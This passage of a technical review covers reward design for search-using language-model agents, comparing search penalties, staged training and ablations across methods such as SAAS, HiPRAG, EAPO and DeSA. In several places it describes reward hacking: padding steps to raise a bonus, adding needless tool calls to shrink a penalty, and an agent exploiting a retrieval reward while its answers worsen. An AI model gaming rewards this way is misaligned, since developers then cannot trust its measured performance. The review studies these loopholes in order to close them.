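The full method adds the penalty only in a second stage of training. SAAS made far fewer searches than a model trained with GRPO on the outcome reward alone, but it was slightly less accurate.

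| Model | Accuracy, outcome only (%) | Accuracy, SAAS (%) | Searches, outcome only | Searches, SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5 | 45.8 | 2.26 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2 | 48.7 | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6 | 52.8 | 2.21 | 1.25 |

The share of questions on which the 7-billion-parameter agent searched despite knowing the answer fell from 100 to 45.9 per cent. A drop this large is strong evidence that the method removes unnecessary first searches, although almost half remain.

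But that agent lost accuracy mainly on multi-hop questions, which the averages don't show. On the three single-hop benchmarks, it was within 0.6 points of the outcome-only agent. On the multi-hop benchmarks, it lost 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.7 on MuSiQue, but gained 0.8 on Bamboogle. It made only 0.96 searches per HotpotQA question, down from 3.02, so the penalty probably removed some necessary searches along with the wasted ones.

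The group minimum may contribute to this. It is the lowest search count among four attempts, so it will sometimes be lower than the number of searches the agent needs to answer reliably. As the agent searches less, the minimum can fall further. The gate withholds the reward for wrong answers, but this limits the decline only when accuracy falls.

### Judging each search separately

The methods above estimate how many searches an attempt needed. HiPRAG instead checks whether each search was necessary. During training, Wu and colleagues run their over-search detector on every attempt. The detector puts each query to the model as a separate question.

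They first changed the format of the trajectory so that a program could divide it into steps. Each step contains reasoning and a conclusion, and a search step also contains the query and the results. GPT-4.1 mini judges whether each search was unnecessary. GPT-5 mini checks the reasoning and conclusion of each step without a search, and a wrong step counts as under-search. If the final answer is correct and the format is valid, the reward is

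reward = 1 + 0.4 × (good steps / all steps)

where a good step is neither over-search nor under-search. An attempt with four steps, one of them an unnecessary search, earns 1.30. The same attempt without an error would earn 1.40. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2 and no bonus.

This rule spares necessary searches more directly than a penalty based on the number of searches. An agent that makes five searches for five facts it doesn't know gets the full bonus, even if another attempt happened to succeed with two. The rule requires an additional answer from the model for every search and a call to a judge for every step.

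Rewarding the proportion of good steps creates another loophole. If the agent adds four obvious but correct statements as separate steps to the attempt above, seven of its eight steps are good and the reward rises from 1.30 to 1.35, even though the agent still makes the unnecessary search. A developer could detect this by tracking the number of steps without a search.

The most useful result for designing a penalty comes from training a 3-billion-parameter model with only half of the bonus. An answer counts as accurate if it contains the reference string.

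| Bonus | Accuracy (%) | Over-search rate (%) | Under-search rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| Avoiding over-search only | 58.8 | 4.9 | 52.7 |
| Avoiding under-search only | 63.3 | 6.6 | 16.9 |
| Both | 64.1 | 4.9 | 38.1 |

Rewarding the agent only for avoiding over-search made it less likely to search. Its under-search rate rose by 5.2 points and its accuracy fell slightly, even though each search was assessed individually and only correct answers could earn the bonus. Carefully detecting unnecessary searches was therefore not enough to protect the necessary ones.

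The way this variant scored attempts without searches may have contributed. Wu and colleagues gave these attempts the average bonus in the training batch, so an agent whose searches would have scored below average could earn more by not searching. The same kind of incentive led the *S1-VL* model to abandon its tools.

The half of the bonus for avoiding under-search accounted for 4.0 of the 4.8 points of improvement. Some of that gain could come from better reasoning rather than better-timed searches. GPT-5 mini, a stronger model than the agent, checks whether each step is true, so this half of the bonus also trains the agent to reason correctly.

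Accuracy also depended on the weight of the bonus. With both halves, it was 59.6 per cent at a weight of 0.2, 64.1 per cent at 0.4 and 62.5 per cent at 0.6. Wu and colleagues attribute the decline at 0.6 to larger differences in reward between correct attempts, which encourage short, cautious plans and discourage extra steps that could correct a mistake.

Two evaluations differ on whether HiPRAG reduces the total number of searches. Wu and colleagues report that a 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 1.75 searches per question with HiPRAG, compared with 2.45 with Search-R1. When Tang and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter agents, HiPRAG searched more than Search-R1 (2.19 against 1.25 times per question) but was more accurate (49.8 against 42.9 per cent). It also searched on every question that the model could have answered from memory. In the same test, SAAS was 1.1 percentage points less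 accurate than HiPRAG but made fewer than half as many searches.

*AutoSearch* (2026), which also trains agents to adapt the number of searches to the question, reports the opposite ranking. In its tests on six question-answering datasets, HiPRAG searched less than Search-R1 on most tasks and was noticeably less accurate. AutoSearch searched little on single-hop questions and more on multi-hop ones, and on most datasets it was more accurate than the other methods with fewer searches. The two evaluations conflict even on whether HiPRAG searches more or less than Search-R1, so neither is a safe basis for choosing a method. A developer would learn more by training the same model with each candidate reward and comparing the results with an outcome-only run.

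## Training for accuracy first and adding the penalty later

The penalties described so far differ in which searches they discourage, but a developer can also choose when the penalty starts. In staged training, the agent first trains on the outcome reward alone, and the developer adds the penalty once accuracy has levelled off. SAAS combines this schedule with its correctness gate and its labels, and one of its ablations tests the schedule.

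### The two stages in SAAS

Tang and colleagues use a different reward in each stage:

Stage I: reward = F1

Stage II: reward = F1 + search term if F1 = 1, otherwise F1

The search term is the label-based penalty, so it is zero or negative. An agent that searches three times on a question labelled "no search" and answers it exactly earns 1 in Stage I and 0.85 in Stage II. An answer with an F1 of 0.67 earns 0.67 in both stages.

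Tang and colleagues make the switch when validation performance stops improving, but they don't specify which score they watch, how long it must stay flat, or at what step they switched. In the instructions for their released code, they mention a separate file for the outcome-only reward but give no switching step.

They delay the penalty because an agent penalised too early may learn to avoid necessary searches before it can use the search tool well. Searching improves accuracy less when the agent does it badly, so a smaller penalty is enough to make guessing earn more reward.

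Results from two teams that used the same 3-billion-parameter base model give a rough estimate of how much searching helps before and after training. Tang and colleagues found that the model answered an average of 20.1 per cent of questions correctly from memory on the four multi-hop benchmarks. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports 29.2 per cent on samples from the same benchmarks when the untrained model was prompted to search, and 45.1 per cent after outcome-only training. Searching therefore added about 9 points before training and 25 points after it. For an agent that makes two searches per question, a fixed penalty on all answers would favour guessing above about 0.045 per search before training and above about 0.125 afterwards. A penalty of 0.05 per search would therefore favour guessing before training but not after it.

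Wu and colleagues had already argued that training should reward format and correctness first and efficiency later. To get this order, HiPRAG relies on giving the efficiency bonus only for correct answers, which are rare at the start of training, rather than on switching rewards partway through.

### Training curves and the staging ablation

In the training chart for the 3-billion-parameter model, F1 and the number of searches both rise during Stage I. After the switch, the number of searches falls sharply from about 2.0 to below 1.0. F1 dips slightly for a while and then stays stable, and training doesn't collapse.

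The drop in searches may look larger on the chart than it was. In Stage II, four of the eight attempts at each question run with search turned off. If the chart includes these attempts in Stage II but not in Stage I, the average would halve at the switch even if the agent's behaviour didn't change. Tang and colleagues don't say which attempts they averaged. The benchmark results are more reliable here and confirm that the finished agent searches much less than one trained on the outcome reward alone.

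Tang and colleagues tested the schedule by training the same model with the penalty active from the start. The table also includes their outcome-only agent for comparison.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 46.5 | 2.26 |
| Penalty added in Stage II | 45.8 | 1.13 |
| Penalty from the start | 40.9 | 0.95 |

Across 1,000 questions, the staged agent makes 1,130 fewer searches than the outcome-only agent and gives 7 fewer correct answers. Applying the penalty from the start of training saves another 180 searches but loses another 49 correct answers.

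The early penalty made the unstaged agent weaker, but the agent still learned to search. It was far more accurate than the base model answering from memory (23.1 per cent) and about as accurate as the *Search-R1* agent of the same size (41.2 per cent with 1.47 searches).

### A second search agent trained in stages

Liu and colleagues found a similar effect with a different shortcut. They wanted their agent to say "I don't know" when it couldn't answer a question, so they gave that response a reward of 0.5 whenever no attempt in the group was correct. When this reward was active from the start of training, the agent often stopped trying to solve hard questions and said "I don't know" instead.

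Their solution also has two stages. They mostly withhold the bonus at first, then apply it fully once the validation score has plateaued, for example for five consecutive steps. In the second stage, they still withhold it on questions where the agent's attempts produce many different answers, because this suggests that the agent is still exploring.

| Version of the 3-billion-parameter agent | Accuracy (%) | "I don't know" responses (%) |
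|---|---|---|
| Staging and the diversity rule | 44.8 | 16.8 |
| Staging only | 43.3 | 20.4 |
| Neither | 37.8 | 35.2 |

Staging raised accuracy by 5.5 points between the last two rows, close to the 4.9-point gain in SAAS. This supports the idea that a shortcut does less harm once the agent can do the task. But the test had only 725 questions, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2 points. The two studies also share several authors and a base model, so they are not fully independent. In addition, the bonus rewards declining to answer, which a search penalty does not do.

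### What staging could add to the gate and labels

The unstaged SAAS run kept both the correctness gate and the labels. Tang and colleagues say the gate is also meant to keep the agent from giving up searches before it has learned to use them. If the gate had been enough on its own, delaying the penalty should have made little difference.

The staged and unstaged runs end with the same reward function. If training always found the best behaviour for a given reward function, both would produce the same agent. Any benefit of staging must therefore come from the path training takes.

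*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) argues for delaying length penalties by considering a model that maximises accuracy minus a fixed penalty per token. The model stops lengthening its reasoning when another token would add less accuracy than the penalty subtracts, which happens before accuracy peaks. This is correct, but it holds whenever the penalty is active, including after a delay. The argument therefore explains why a penalty reduces accuracy, but not why starting it later should reduce accuracy less.

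Tang and colleagues suggest that an early penalty constrains the agent before it can use the tool reliably. They don't show how this happens, so the following explanation is an inference.

Early in training, the SAAS penalty acts mostly on easy questions. When a "need search" question has only one correct attempt, that attempt sets the group minimum, so it receives no penalty. On a "no search" question, the agent may get all four answers right with 0, 1, 1 and 2 searches. GRPO then assigns advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, which strongly encourages the agent to skip the search.

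The opposite lesson, that searching helps on hard questions, is harder to learn at this point. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, only 34 per cent of groups of four contain both right and wrong answers, compared with 88 per cent if the chance is 50 per cent. Partial credit from F1 adds some signal in groups without this mix. Because the same model handles all the questions, it could carry the habit of skipping searches from easy ones to hard ones. Stage I would give it time to learn why searching is useful before the penalty begins.

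Two experiments with visual agents are consistent with parts of this explanation. *FaithEyes* (2026) tested giving the agent a bonus for useful tool calls only when its answer was correct. The number of calls fell towards zero and never recovered. On questions the agent couldn't answer, neither good nor bad tool calls earned a bonus, so it had no incentive to keep its calls working. Likewise, applying an efficiency penalty only to correct answers doesn't reward a well-chosen search that ends in a wrong answer.

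*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers evidence that behavior learned early in training persists. It trained an agent first with rewards for tool use and then on answer accuracy alone. In the second stage, the agent still made about three to five tool calls per question, while an agent trained only on accuracy made about one. However, the first stage taught tool use much more directly than Stage I of SAAS does, and the second stage had no penalty that could have reversed the behavior.

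#### Other explanations for the gap

The unstaged SAAS agent trained under the penalty for the whole run, while the staged agent trained under it only for the second part. The unstaged agent's lower accuracy could therefore come from the amount of penalised training rather than its timing. To separate these effects, a developer could stop an unstaged run after the same number of penalised steps, or apply the penalty first and remove it later.

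The staged agent may also have trained longer overall. Tang and colleagues report one pass through the training data, but they don't say whether this means one pass in total or one per stage.

GRPO's normalisation could also be responsible. *DLER* (2025) studied a reasoning model trained with a simple limit on response length and found that it lost accuracy under GRPO. Normalising rewards over the whole batch instead of within each group restored much of the stability and accuracy, while responses still became shorter. If the same is true of search penalties, changing the normalisation could provide some of the benefit of staging without a schedule. Training with the unstaged SAAS penalty and batch-wise reward normalisation would test this.

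#### A schedule built into the reward

Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, propose a method that is meant to produce the same order without a switch. It computes two separate advantages. One compares the accuracy of all attempts in a group. The other compares only the correct attempts, by this score:

efficiency = 1 / (tool calls + 1)

The efficiency advantage is zero unless at least two attempts in a group are correct. With groups of four attempts, about 5 per cent of groups meet this condition when the success rate is 10 per cent, rising to about 69 per cent when the success rate is 50 per cent. The pressure to use fewer tools therefore grows as the agent improves, which Yan and colleagues call an implicit curriculum. They report that their visual agent's rate of tool use fell from 98 to 2 per cent while its accuracy increased.

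The method also gives the developer more control over the penalty's size. When every answer in a group is correct, the accuracy part contributes nothing to the update, and the efficiency part has its own weight. Halving that weight halves the push towards fewer calls, whereas halving the SAAS penalty has no effect in such a group.

But this curriculum works question by question. An agent can already answer some easy questions at the start, so it can learn to stop using the tool on those long before it has learned to use it on harder ones. The gate in SAAS allows the same thing, and a separate Stage I seems to have helped there. The result from Yan and colleagues is also a weak guide for search agents, because they tested a visual agent.

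### The comparison that is missing

SAAS delays the start of its penalty and makes the penalty boundary-aware, meaning that it depends on whether the current model needs to search. A training method could use both of these features, either one alone, or neither.

| | Penalty from the start | Penalty after accuracy levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Lower accuracy than outcome-only training, and collapse around step 250 | Not reported |
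| Boundary-aware penalty | 40.9% accuracy, 0.95 searches | 45.8% accuracy, 1.13 searches |

Tang and colleagues contrast the smooth second stage of SAAS with the collapse under the fixed penalty. The two runs differ in both the kind of penalty and its timing, so we can't tell which difference prevented the collapse. Only the bottom row isolates the timing. The left column compares the two penalties only loosely, because Tang and colleagues give few details of the fixed-penalty run.

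No experiment appears to have tested a fixed penalty added late. Such a test would be useful in practice because the labels require four extra attempts at every training question. If a late fixed penalty reached about 45 per cent accuracy with a similar number of searches, the schedule would account for most of the benefit, and many developers could do without labels. If accuracy fell to 41 per cent or training collapsed, the labels would be worth the extra attempts. A fair test would start both penalties from the same Stage I checkpoint and adjust the fixed one until both agents searched about equally often.

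The break-even estimates above give some reason to expect a late fixed penalty to do better than an early one. The training of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI, is a precedent. According to the blogger morluto, its developers finished ordinary reinforcement learning, chose a checkpoint that balanced performance with length, and then trained it with stronger length penalties and a much lower limit on response length. However, that penalty applied to text rather than searches, and a model can often shorten its text without losing information.

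*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) tested another fixed penalty in a search agent that works with images and text. The rule multiplies the outcome reward by 0.9 if the agent makes any tool call. The paper concludes that such a rule can produce a "tool-shy" agent that searches too little on questions that need outside knowledge. The rule works much like a correctness gate, because a wrong answer with a reward of zero loses nothing, but the agent still became too reluctant to search. The test doesn't compare starting the penalty early with starting it late.

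Even the comparison in the bottom row is weakly supported. Tang and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, no confidence intervals and no matched training lengths. Their other ablations on the same model changed the label threshold or froze the labels, and accuracy fell by 2.1 to 3.0 points each time. If part of those differences is due to chance, the 4.9-point loss is weaker evidence than it looks, although it is still the largest. A developer with enough computing power should run both schedules at least three times before relying on the difference.

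### Detecting the plateau

Tang and colleagues don't compare different switching times, so a developer has to use judgement in applying their general rule. Liu and colleagues give a more specific example, five flat steps, but it doesn't transfer directly to another set-up because batch sizes differ. Five steps cover 320 questions in their training, which uses batches of 64, and 2,560 in SAAS, which uses batches of 512.

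The size of the validation set matters too. Liu and colleagues describe a set of 80 questions, so a single answer changes the score by 1.25 points, and an agent that is still improving slowly could easily look flat for five steps. With 500 questions, one answer changes the score by 0.2 points. A reasonable rule is to switch when the average of the last five evaluations is less than half a point above the average of the five before. These numbers are a judgement, and no experiment specifically supports them.

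Flat accuracy also doesn't prove that the agent has learned to search, because accuracy could be flat too if the agent stopped using its tool early, as the video model in ParaVT did. Before switching, the developer should therefore check that nearly all search calls are valid, and should measure accuracy on the validation set with search turned on and off. Dividing the difference by the average number of searches gives the break-even penalty per search when the penalty applies to all answers. If the break-even penalty is 0.10, a planned penalty of 0.05 leaves some room, but if it is 0.04, the agent needs more training or a smaller penalty. The developer must again judge how much room to leave.

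A plateau in overall accuracy can hide large differences between questions. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) argues that a length penalty should start only when the model can reason well enough, and that shortening every response regardless of the model's ability can make training collapse. Its method therefore uses the number of correct attempts in each group to decide when to apply the penalty. A developer could likewise track single-hop and multi-hop accuracy separately, and add the penalty only after both have levelled off.

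### Saving a checkpoint and running a control

Before the switch, the developer should save everything needed to resume training exactly:

- the model and the state of the optimiser
- the frozen copy of the starting model that limits drift
- the position in the training data
- the answer, F1 score and number of searches for each validation question

The SAAS code saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records the labels, search counts, scores and rewards for every set of attempts. Tang and colleagues say these records are enough to recompute their metrics later. A developer can use them to check whether the agent began to fail on the same questions where it stopped searching.

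The most useful precaution is to continue two runs from the saved checkpoint, one with the penalty and one without. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) did this with a length penalty for an agent that judges code. Only the run without the penalty lost reward late in training. A developer who saw only that run might have expected a penalty to make the loss worse.

The same paper reports that applying the penalty continuously can reduce exploration. In that comparison, the median number of turns fell from 10 to 7 and the success rate from 62.3 to 59.1 per cent. This penalty already excluded failed attempts and rare successes on hard problems, so accuracy still needs to be monitored after the switch, even with a gate.

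### How large a dip to accept

Tang and colleagues call the dip in F1 mild and temporary, but they don't say how large it was or how long it lasted. Their finished agents were 0.7 to 1.5 points less accurate than the outcome-only agents. A developer might accept a loss of up to 3 points shortly after the switch if the agent recovers to within 1.5 points of the control run. The 1.5-point limit has some basis in these results, but the 3-point limit is a guess.

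Comparing the two runs question by question makes a small loss easier to judge. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, there are 40 that only the control gets right and 25 that only the penalised agent gets right. The net loss is 15 questions, or 3 percentage points. Its standard error is about √(40 + 25) ≈ 8 questions, or 1.6 percentage points. The loss is just under two standard errors, so it would be sensible to wait for another evaluation before stopping the run.

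The developer should roll back if the drop in accuracy persists over several evaluations while the number of searches keeps falling. A smaller average drop is also a reason to roll back if it comes almost entirely from questions that the model can't answer from memory, because the penalty was supposed to preserve searches for those questions.

A rollback should restore the saved checkpoint, not just turn off the penalty. In the *FaithEyes* experiment, the agent's tool calls never recovered once they disappeared.

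The right change for the next attempt depends on which groups the searches disappeared from. A smaller penalty reduces the pressure to search less in groups with both right and wrong answers, but in groups where every answer is correct, the developer has to change how the algorithm normalises the rewards. If the break-even penalty was low when the penalty was added, the agent probably needs a longer first stage.

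### Switching too early or too late

The unstaged SAAS run is the extreme case of switching too early. Tang and colleagues report no results for a switch halfway through Stage I, so it isn't clear whether accuracy improves gradually as the switch is delayed or whether a short first stage would be enough.

An agent can lose the behaviour that the second stage is meant to encourage if that stage starts too late. Liu and colleagues found this when they gave no reward for "I don't know" in the first stage. By the time they activated the bonus, the agent had stopped giving that response and couldn't relearn it. Its final rate of "I don't know" responses was 0 per cent, and its accuracy was 40.7 per cent, compared with 44.8 per cent for the full method.

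Search agents face a similar risk, because outcome-only training nearly eliminates attempts without a search. If an agent skips the search in 1 per cent of its attempts, only about 4 per cent of groups of four attempts will include one without a search. In the other groups, a penalty can favour attempts with fewer searches, but it can't reward the agent for making none.

SAAS evidently avoided this, since its agent learned to skip many searches in Stage II. The attempts with search turned off may have helped by giving the model regular practice at answering from memory. Adding a fixed penalty late would not provide that practice, so it might reduce repeated searches but not the first unnecessary one.

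Liu and colleagues solved their version of the problem by activating the bonus in the first stage whenever "I don't know" fell below 5 per cent of responses. Higher thresholds of 20 and 30 per cent lowered accuracy to 39.2 and 41.4 per cent. The developer of a search agent could do the equivalent by running a small share of Stage I attempts with search turned off, or by switching stages before attempts without a search disappear. No published work has tested either option, but the developer can at least monitor the share of attempts without a search from the beginning, which takes no extra resources.

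## Gradual penalties and other training orders

SAAS adds its penalty to every question at the same training step, although the agent may still fail most multi-hop questions when its average accuracy levels off. A gradual penalty could start on the single-hop questions without penalizing the multi-hop ones, and the developer wouldn't have to choose when to switch.

### A penalty that grows with the success rate

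Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, built such a penalty into EAPO (Efficient Agentic Policy Optimization), a method for training agents that can search and run Python code. They multiply each attempt's reward by

multiplier = d + (1 − d) × e

Here *d* is the difficulty of the question, measured as the share of attempts in the group that are wrong. The efficiency factor *e* compares an attempt's tool calls with the lowest number in any correct attempt:

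e = exp(−β × (calls − minimum))

Attempts at the minimum and attempts without a tool call have e = 1. If e = 0.8, the multiplier cuts the reward by 2 per cent at d = 0.9 and by 18 per cent at d = 0.1.

The main experiments use a much steeper penalty, with β = 1, so a single extra call lowers *e* to 0.37. The table shows the share of the reward that an attempt loses at this setting.

| Difficulty | 1 extra call | 2 extra calls | 5 extra calls |
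|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6% | 9% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 78% | 89% |

If the agent's success on a question rises from 2 attempts in 16 to 14 in 16, the share of the reward lost to one extra call rises from 8 to 55 per cent, without any change in the settings. When every attempt in a group fails, d = 1 and the multiplier has no effect, so the penalty can't dominate the learning signal for that group.

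The difficulty term also protects rare successes. Suppose that 2 of 16 attempts are correct, one with the minimum number of calls and one with three more. Under EAPO, the longer attempt gets a reward of 0.88 and an advantage of +2.45. With *e* alone as the multiplier, its reward would be 0.05 and its advantage −0.07, so the update would slightly discourage one of the only two correct answers.

#### Attempts with the tools turned off

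Chen and colleagues forbid tools in the prompt and block any tool calls in two of the 16 attempts in each group. They do this because ordinary training produces very few attempts without tools. It also avoids a danger of starting a penalty late, when the agent may no longer answer anything directly. Training converged about as fast as with other methods.

SAAS compares its tool-free attempts only with one another, but EAPO ranks them together with the attempts that search, so a correct tool-free attempt sets the minimum number of tool calls to 0. This is a problem on questions that the agent answers well only because it searches. If the agent is always right after two searches and right 30 per cent of the time from memory, there is a 42 per cent chance that exactly one of the two tool-free attempts is correct. That attempt then receives a reward of 1 and an advantage of +3.77, while each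 of the 14 attempts that search receives a reward of 0.19 and an advantage of −0.19.

EAPO's measure of difficulty falls as the agent gets better at searching, so the penalty can become most severe on searches the agent has just learned to do well. In this example, searching still earns more on average than guessing (about 0.58 against 0.30), because the minimum stays at two when both guesses fail.

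Chen and colleagues also apply the multiplier to the −1 reward for a badly formatted attempt, so an agent can reduce the penalty by making unnecessary calls. At d = 0.1, two extra calls shrink it to −0.22. Applying the multiplier only to positive rewards would close this loophole.

### How far the EAPO results support a gradual penalty

The table compares EAPO with GRPO on the four usual multi-hop benchmarks.

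| Model | F1, GRPO | F1, EAPO | Tool calls, GRPO | Tool calls, EAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.3 | 42.9 | 2.54 | 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.8 | 51.6 | 2.87 | 2.08 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 48.7 | 52.2 | 3.04 | 2.11 |

Across these and five mathematics benchmarks, Chen and colleagues report relative improvements of 7 to 10 per cent, or 4 or 5 points, with 18 to 25 per cent fewer tool calls. For the 7-billion-parameter model, most of the gain in the table comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where F1 rose from 45.0 to 58.6.

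SAAS lost a little accuracy compared with GRPO, so a method that gains accuracy looks better. But EAPO changes more than the penalty. It also gives 1.5 times the usual weight to the words the model was least sure of in correct attempts, and to those it was most sure of in wrong ones. Removing one component at a time from the 7-billion-parameter agent gave these results on HotpotQA:

| Version | F1 | Tool calls |
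|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.4 | 2.62 |
| EAPO | 54.1 | 1.99 |
| EAPO without the penalty | 51.2 | 3.49 |
| EAPO without the word weights | 51.4 | 1.48 |
| EAPO without the initial supervised training | 32.7 | 2.03 |

Without the word weights, the penalised agent scored 3.0 points lower than GRPO, similar to the 4.0 points that SAAS lost on the same benchmark. But the version without the penalty also did worse than GRPO, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

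None of the versions isolates the effect of the difficulty term *d*, which would require removing *d* and keeping *e*. The version without the penalty removes both. Chen and colleagues rely instead on training curves for several values of β. Performance was similar across these values for roughly the first 25 steps, which they attribute to the difficulty term weakening the penalty while accuracy is low. But the curves might have stayed close at first even without the difficulty term, because all the runs presumably started from the same model, and on mathematics a wrong answer earns 0 whatever the value of β. Later in training, very large values of β lowered accuracy.

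Before reinforcement learning, EAPO's agent learned from 10,000 worked examples of tool use, and without them it scored more than 21 points lower (last row of the table). This result matters most for whether a first stage is necessary. The agent already knew how to use its tools when the penalty began, so the examples may have served the same purpose as Stage I in SAAS. EAPO is therefore evidence that developers can omit a hard switch, but not that an agent can learn to search while a penalty applies.

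### Delayed and gradual penalties on length

Reasoning models that don't use tools offer more examples, since developers often penalise them for writing too much. Kimi k1.5 is the best-known precedent, but the evidence that its penalty was delayed is weak. The technical report, *Kimi k1.5* (2025), lists a length penalty among its methods for using long reasoning to improve short-answer models. The claim that the penalty came later rests on morluto's account, which describes a separate phase with "stronger length penalties". The word "stronger" may mean that ordinary training already included a weaker penalty, in which case the developers increased the penalty rather than delaying it.

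The short-reasoning version scored 60.8 on AIME, a difficult math competition, compared with 77.5 for the long-reasoning version. On the easier MATH 500, the short version scored 94.6 and the long version 96.2. Shortening the reasoning clearly lowered scores more on the hard problems, but the penalty isn't responsible for the whole loss, because other methods also contributed to the short version.

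*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares two ways of penalizing reasoning steps in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A fixed penalty on every step severely reduced accuracy on AIME, while a total penalty spread evenly over the steps reduced it much less. The harm therefore came from the way the penalty accumulated, not simply from having a penalty.

Other methods make the penalty depend on accuracy in ways that a search agent could copy:

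- *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) switches the penalty off for a question until the group's accuracy reaches a threshold, then strengthens it as accuracy rises.
- *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on a correct answer by *s* to the power γ, where *s* is the share of correct attempts. EAPO's penalty has the same form with γ = 1, since *s* is 1 − *d*. With γ = 2, a question that the model gets right 10 per cent of the time would carry 1 per cent of the full penalty instead of 10.
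- *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) adjusts one penalty for the whole run according to the model's current accuracy, with a reference level of 62 per cent.
- Short-RL, as the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes it, turns the penalty off entirely if accuracy in a batch drops.

The last two have an advantage over the switch in SAAS because they can automatically ease the efficiency pressure when accuracy drops, though this wouldn't restore a search habit the agent had already lost.

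Two other methods adjust the reward early in training. *Adaptive Deep Reasoning* (2025) trains a model to choose between short and long reasoning, and phases in the reward for short reasoning so that one style doesn't take over and make training collapse. *Not All Tokens Matter* starts with a length bonus and switches to a length penalty once validation accuracy stabilises. For a search agent, the equivalent of the length bonus would be a reward for every search, which could encourage the call inflation described earlier.

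All of these methods concern text rather than searches, so they are useful as designs to try but don't show how a delayed search penalty would perform.

### Rewarding retrieval before answers

A developer can also train the agent to find evidence before training it to answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose this method, called DeSA (Decoupling Search-and-Answering), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*. In Stage 1, an attempt earns a reward of 1 if any retrieved passage contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the agent's answer. In Stage 2, it earns the usual exact-match reward.

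Their reason is that agents trained only on answers search badly. In 23 per cent of attempts, a 3-billion-parameter model did not search, repeated a query or issued an invalid one. The table shows that model's results through the two stages.

| | Outcome reward only | DeSA after Stage 1 | DeSA after Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with flawed searching (%) | 23.4 | 14.6 | 7.0 |
| Answer appears in retrieved text (%) | 59.5 | 62.6 | 64.5 |
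| Exact match (%) | 36.0 | 29.2 | 40.3 |

Averaged over the seven benchmarks, DeSA scored 0.363, compared with 0.336 for outcome-only training. With a 7-billion-parameter model the scores were 0.418 and 0.396.

To test whether the order mattered, Wang and colleagues trained the smaller model on both rewards at once, weighted equally, and it scored 0.350. About half of DeSA's gain therefore came from adding the retrieval reward and half from putting it first. The order accounts for only 1.3 points, and more than two-fifths of that comes from Bamboogle, a benchmark so small that a few questions can move the score by several points.

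In another experiment, Wang and colleagues deducted 0.2 in Stage 1 from any attempt with flawed searching, such as a duplicate or invalid query. Final accuracy was 0.347, compared with 0.363 without the penalty. The penalty seems to have done some harm even though it targeted plainly wasteful searches and applied only while the agent was learning to search. The researchers suggest that it restricted the agent's ability to find the evidence.

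#### When the first stage is the one that gets hacked

A longer first stage in SAAS can't lead the agent to game a penalty, because Stage I rewards only correct answers. DeSA first rewards the agent for retrieving the answer, regardless of whether its final answer is correct, and the agent exploited this reward at the expense of answering. Exact match rose until about step 50 and then dropped abruptly, while the share of attempts that retrieved the answer kept rising.

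Wang and colleagues started Stage 2 from checkpoints at steps 50, 100 and 200. When they started it after exact match had dropped, the agent needed much more training to recover its ability to answer, and training was less stable. They recommend switching to Stage 2 at the last checkpoint before exact match starts to fall. A developer could not have detected the drop from the reward alone, because the reward kept rising steadily.

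DeSA is also a poor guide to efficiency because it treats every attempt without a search as flawed, even when the model can answer from memory and a search penalty should encourage it to do so. A developer could still use retrieval training to prepare an agent for a penalty. The agent would enter the penalised stage writing better queries, so each search would add more accuracy and the break-even penalty would be higher.

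### Learning most from the attempts that search most

*CuSearch* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) selects which attempts the model learns from and leaves the reward unchanged. At each step, the model makes three attempts at each of 64 questions, and the update uses 96 of these 192 attempts. One version always takes the attempts with the most searches. The other sets a target, starting at one search, and raises it when at least 96 attempts exceed it.

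Keeping only the longer attempts in the update can encourage searching, even though searches themselves earn no reward. Suppose the agent attempts a question with 0, 2 and 4 searches, and only the attempt with 2 is wrong. Ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71. If the update keeps only the two longer attempts, their advantages are −1 and +1, and the agent gets no credit for answering correctly without searching.

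The table gives average exact-match scores for a 3-billion-parameter model in two settings. In the first, a language model simulates the search engine. In the second, the agent searches a fixed collection of documents, as in *Search-R1*.

| Attempts used in the update | Simulated engine (%) | Fixed documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 192 | 44.5 | 35.9 |
| All attempts at half as many questions | 39.3 | 33.2 |
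| The 96 with the most searches | 52.9 | 37.5 |
| 96 chosen by the rising target | 56.3 | 40.9 |
| The 96 with the fewest searches | 20.4 | 18.3 |

Choosing 96 attempts at random gave 41.9 per cent with the simulated engine, and choosing the 96 with the highest reward gave 41.8. The improvement therefore comes from preferring attempts with more searches, not from using fewer attempts. When Shen and colleagues tested the agent with a real search engine, it still led GRPO by 5.1 points.

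The last row is the most informative for anyone adding a penalty. That agent faced no deduction for searching but learned mainly from attempts with little or no searching, and in both settings it was only about half as accurate as the agent trained on all attempts. An early search penalty also shifts learning towards short attempts, so the result supports the idea that an agent needs practice at searching before a developer discourages it. However, this case is more extreme than a penalty, which usually leaves the longer attempts in the update.

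*CuSearch* has the opposite weakness, in that it favours successful attempts with pointless searches over equally successful short ones. The average number of searches grew faster with its rising target than with ordinary training. The method could suit a first stage of training, with a penalty added later. Using both at once would make little sense, because *CuSearch* would select for training the attempts that the penalty marks down.

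### Ordering the training questions

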